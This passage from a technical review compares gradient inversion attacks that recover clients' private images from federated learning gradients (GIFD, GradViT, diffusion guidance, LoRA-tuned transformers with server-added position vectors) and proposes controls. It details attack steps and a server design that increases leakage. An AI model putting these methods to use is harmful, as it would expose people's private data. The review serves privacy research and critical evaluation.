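A short latent code may be unable to describe one particular photograph. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *GIFD*, deal with this by also searching the generator's internal layers:

1. Find the latent code whose image best matches the gradient.
2. Run the code through the generator's first layers and treat the resulting features as the new unknowns.
3. Adjust these features to improve the match, while limiting the sum of the absolute changes so that the image stays realistic.
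4. Move to the next layer and repeat, down to a chosen depth.
5. Return the image from the stage that matched the gradient best.

The main tests were attacks on a ResNet-18 with random weights, using the gradient of one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time. The attacker had the generators BigGAN for ImageNet photographs and StyleGAN2 for faces, but no batch statistics. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels. GGL and GIAS are earlier generator-based attacks.

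| Attack | What it adjusts | ImageNet | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping attack | pixels | 17.1 | 15.4 |
| GGL | latent code | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| GIAS | latent code, then the generator's weights | 17.5 | 20.2 |
| GIFD | latent code, then internal features | 20.1 | 21.3 |

GIFD improved on the pixel search by 3 decibels for ImageNet and 6 for faces, which are easier for a generator to learn because they resemble one another more. It also did better on the four other networks in the study, but ResNet-18 remained harder to attack than a small convolutional network. On ImageNet, the PSNR of images recovered from the small network was 5.7 decibels higher than from ResNet-18 under the Geiping attack and 5.5 higher under GIFD. The generator helped less with larger batches. With ResNet-18, GIFD's PSNR fell from 20.6 decibels for single images to 16.8 for pairs and 13.8 for batches of 32, where its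 lead over the Geiping attack was 1.7 decibels.

GGL's scores barely depend on the gradient. Across the five networks, they stayed between 13.3 and 14.4 decibels, while the Geiping attack's ranged from 13.4 to 22.8. When Fang and colleagues added noise to the gradients of ImageNet photographs, clipped them, pruned them or masked them with Soteria, GGL scored 12.7 or 12.8 every time. The gradient apparently contributed little beyond the class of the image. Guo and colleagues similarly say that searches over latent codes don't recover the original inputs, though they rate the visual quality as high and the method as insensitive to batch size, resolution, training and architecture.

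GIFD had to stop its search before the generator's last layers, because searching further matched the gradient more closely but produced images less like the originals. Fang and colleagues chose the stopping point using a separate set of images for which they had the originals. Some of GIFD's accuracy therefore comes from the generator's limits on the search, which can rule out less accurate images that match the gradient better.

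### Statistics borrowed from another network

A pretrained network that isn't a generator can also serve as a learned prior. GradViT, a 2022 attack by Ali Hatamizadeh and colleagues, targets vision transformers, which normally have no batch normalization statistics to match. It uses the statistics of a separate, pretrained convolutional network instead, penalizing guesses whose activations in that network have unusual means and variances. The penalty is the same as GradInversion's, but it is applied to a network that the client never trained.

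According to Valadi and colleagues, GradViT reconstructed images of 224 by 224 pixels and found transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks. They left learned priors out of their own tests because a server in a privacy-sensitive project may lack suitable data, and they state that their conclusions do not extend to GradViT. Their failure to recover an image from ViT-B/16 is therefore not evidence that the network would resist GradViT. But DeepInversion showed that the kind of penalty GradViT uses can produce realistic images by itself, so GradViT's reconstructions need to be checked against the originals.

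### Diffusion guided by a noisy gradient

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. Meng and colleagues use the client's gradient to steer those steps:

1. The model estimates the noise in the current image and subtracts it, which gives a guess at the finished picture.
2. The attacker runs this guess through the client's network and measures how far its gradient is from the observed one.
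3. The model produces the next, slightly less noisy image. The attacker shifts it in a direction that combines the model's usual random step with the step that reduces the gradient distance fastest.

The weight on the gradient's direction in step 3 strongly affects reconstruction quality. For single 256 by 256 photographs of faces and a small convolutional network, a weight of 0.2 gave a PSNR of 41.1 decibels, which Meng and colleagues report as their main result. A weight of 0.01 gave 26.9, and a weight of 0.8 gave 35.6. Larger batches also lowered the PSNR, to 24.5 decibels for batches of two and 12.1 for batches of eight.

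The attack is meant for clients who add noise to their gradients. Gaussian noise reduced the PSNR to 28.0 decibels at a variance of 0.0001, 15.0 at 0.01 and 9.0 at 0.1. With a noisy gradient, the reconstructed image improves for a while and then deteriorates as the process starts to fit the noise. Meng and colleagues report the PSNR at its peak, which favors the attacker because an attacker without the original image could not identify that point.

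Their comparison with older attacks is unreliable. The paper presents the older attacks' scores as results for faces and its small convolutional network. But the five scores for attacks that Fang and colleagues also tested match *GIFD*'s scores for 64 by 64 ImageNet photographs and an untrained ResNet-18 to four decimal places, except that GGL's and GIAS's are swapped. The scores for noisy gradients closely follow *GIFD*'s results for faces, except that GGL has 13.90 decibels instead of 14.90. With *GIFD*'s figure, the new attack's lead would shrink from 1.08 decibels to 0.08. The 41.1-decibel result still shows that the small network's gradient determined most of the picture, but the paper does not establish that older attacks would have failed to recover it.

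A diffusion model trained on a large collection of faces did not overcome ResNet-18's resistance. Even with clean gradients, the attack by Meng and colleagues reached only 10.8 decibels on faces. GIFD reached 21.3 decibels on faces, but its images had a sixteenth as many pixels, and it searched by cosine distance rather than Euclidean distance. The gap therefore doesn't show which kind of generator works better on a ResNet.

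### Vision transformers trained with low-rank updates

Many clients now fine-tune a large pretrained network by training only a small part of it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. In ViT-Small, a transformer with 384 features per patch, a square W has 147,456 weights, while B and A together have only 12,288 at rank 16. The client shares gradients only for B and A, so the attacker gets less information. Guo and colleagues found that attacks on this kind of training worked on small images but did poorly on ImageNet photographs.

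*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) attacked a ViT-Small pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned with LoRA. Searches from different starting points ended at different images with nearly identical gradients, including images with their patches in the wrong order. A generator did not solve the problem, as GIAS also produced jumbled patches when it used a small GAN trained on images similar to the client's, but not on the client's own images.

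Their solution is to have the server add a trainable position vector for each patch in the later blocks of the transformer. The gradients of these vectors show how the loss depends on each location, which helps the attacker put the patches in order. The table compares average PSNR in decibels for GIAS on single images, with and without the added vectors.

| Images | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
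| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 | 15.8 | 25.9 |
| Cars, 64 by 64 | 9.0 | 20.8 |
| Faces, 128 by 128 | 11.7 | 19.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the vectors raised PSNR from 12.1 to 21.0 decibels at a batch size of 4 but helped much less at 16 and 32. When a client took two to eight local steps on 16 images, GIAS reached only 13.1 to 13.6 decibels even with the vectors. The vectors helped less with attacks that don't use a generator. On single CIFAR-10 images, GradViT's PSNR rose from 15.0 to 16.6 decibels, while the PSNR of APRIL, which exploits position gradients, fell from 12.8 to 12.0.

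Badiya and colleagues call the server honest-but-curious because it doesn't tamper with the weights or the clients' training, and because the added vectors slightly improved accuracy. However, the server's operator chooses the architecture so that updates will reveal more, which is closer to malicious behavior. The result shows the risk of accepting an unusual architecture from the server. It isn't evidence about ordinary transformers, and it provides little evidence about ResNets, which have no patches or position vectors.

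### How much of the picture comes from the gradient

A convincing reconstruction can mean that the gradient contained the image but a search without the learned prior could not find it, or that the generator filled in plausible content that was not recovered from the gradient. The published results include examples of both.

Badiya and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that the gradient can supply the content. The generator was the same with and without the position vectors, so it cannot account for the extra 10 decibels on CIFAR-10. Fang and colleagues' tests on cartoons also support this. GIFD used a BigGAN generator trained on ImageNet photographs, yet it reached 22.8 decibels on cartoons of guitars, elephants and horses, compared with 15.9 for the Geiping attack. A generator trained mainly on photographs is unlikely to have supplied the details of particular cartoons, though the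 test used only 15 pictures.

The clearest case of invented content comes from noisy gradients of faces. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, GGL scored 14.9 decibels and GIFD scored 13.7. Fang and colleagues explain that the gradient no longer held enough information for an accurate copy, but that GGL could still generate well-formed faces. These scored fairly well even though they were quite different from the originals. Judged only by average score, GGL would therefore rank as the more successful attack despite producing the wrong people's faces.

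#### Unfamiliar images and lost details

Du and colleagues tested an attack on client images that differ from those the generator has learned. The attacker used a generator trained on ImageNet to try to recover pictures from four other collections, covering complex scenes, textures, unusual objects and artistic styles. For each pair of pictures with similar labels, the attack recovered the ImageNet picture much better. For instance, separate, transparent bubbles were easier to recover than dense blue ones, and the attack struggled with painted and cartoon guitars.

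Fang and colleagues' results suggest that generator-based attacks do worse on unfamiliar pictures at least partly because of the generator, and not just because such pictures might be harder for any attack. The Geiping attack, which uses no generator, did better on paintings (18.3 decibels) than on photographs of the same kinds of subject (15.7). GIFD beat it by 6.3 decibels on the photographs but by only 1.0 on the paintings. GIAS did worse than the Geiping attack on the paintings, so its generator hurt its results there.

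A generator can miss fine detail even in the kinds of images it was trained on. Du and colleagues recovered images of clocks from ImageNet, the dataset used to train their BigGAN, but not the correct time. They argue that gradients reflect the features of a category more than the details of one picture, and that the generator likewise learns what clocks have in common. Their pixel search, which used no generator, lost the time too, so the generator was not the only obstacle. A generator could also mislead by drawing sharp hands that show the wrong time, whereas a blur would make the uncertainty visible.

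#### Starting from a damaged copy of the real image

Valadi and colleagues point out that attacks with learned priors can't separate the prior's contribution from the gradient's. To measure the difference, they replaced the prior with the client's own image mixed with noise, which let them control its accuracy. They ran the full attack starting from various mixtures between the intact image and pure noise, on five classifiers adapted to CIFAR-10.

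Swin-T and SwinV2-T gave accurate reconstructions from every starting point, including pure noise. For ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, the result got steadily worse as the starting image became noisier. On MaxViT-T, LPIPS rose from 0.014 to 0.131. The final images were much cleaner than the starting ones, but Valadi and colleagues attribute much of that to the total variation penalty, which removes noise whether or not the gradient contains information about the image. They conclude that a prior can help only to the extent that the gradient reveals the image.

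The experiment does not set an upper bound on what a prior can contribute, although they describe it as one because no realistic prior includes the client's own pixels. A damaged copy affects only the start of the search, while a generator restricts every step. In the two-pixel example, a pixel search that begins with half the correct contrast reaches only about 55 percent of it after 1,000 steps, but a suitable generator gives the exact image. A network that resists an attack starting from a damaged copy might therefore still leak to an attacker with a good generator. The experiment did not include a ResNet, so it does not show how much a prior could add there.

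#### Controls

A simple check on the starting-point experiment would be to repeat it with the gradient term switched off. If total variation alone cleaned up the images equally well, the gradient contributed nothing. The diffusion attack needs the same check. Meng and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 0.8 on the gradient's direction, but not zero, which would have shown what the model generates without the gradient.

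Another control is to run the attack on the gradient of a different image from the same class and score the result against the original target. Any remaining similarity comes from the label and the generator. Researchers could also check whether a reconstruction is closer to its original than to other images of the same class, a stricter version of the retrieval test that Yin and colleagues used for GradInversion. The comparison should include the nearest images in the generator's training set, in case the generator has reproduced one.

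The gradient distance of a wrong reconstruction helps explain the error. The real image has a distance of zero if the gradient is clean and the attacker reproduces the client's computation exactly. If the wrong image fits almost as well, to within noise or rounding error, this indicates that the two images could not be told apart from the gradient and that the prior determined which one was returned. If the wrong image fits clearly worse, the gradient contained information that the search did not use.

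The most direct way to test whether a private detail in a reconstruction came from the gradient is to change that detail in the client's photograph. A researcher could, for example, move the hands of a clock, compute the new gradient and rerun the attack from the same starting point. If the hands in the reconstruction move to match, their position came from the gradient.
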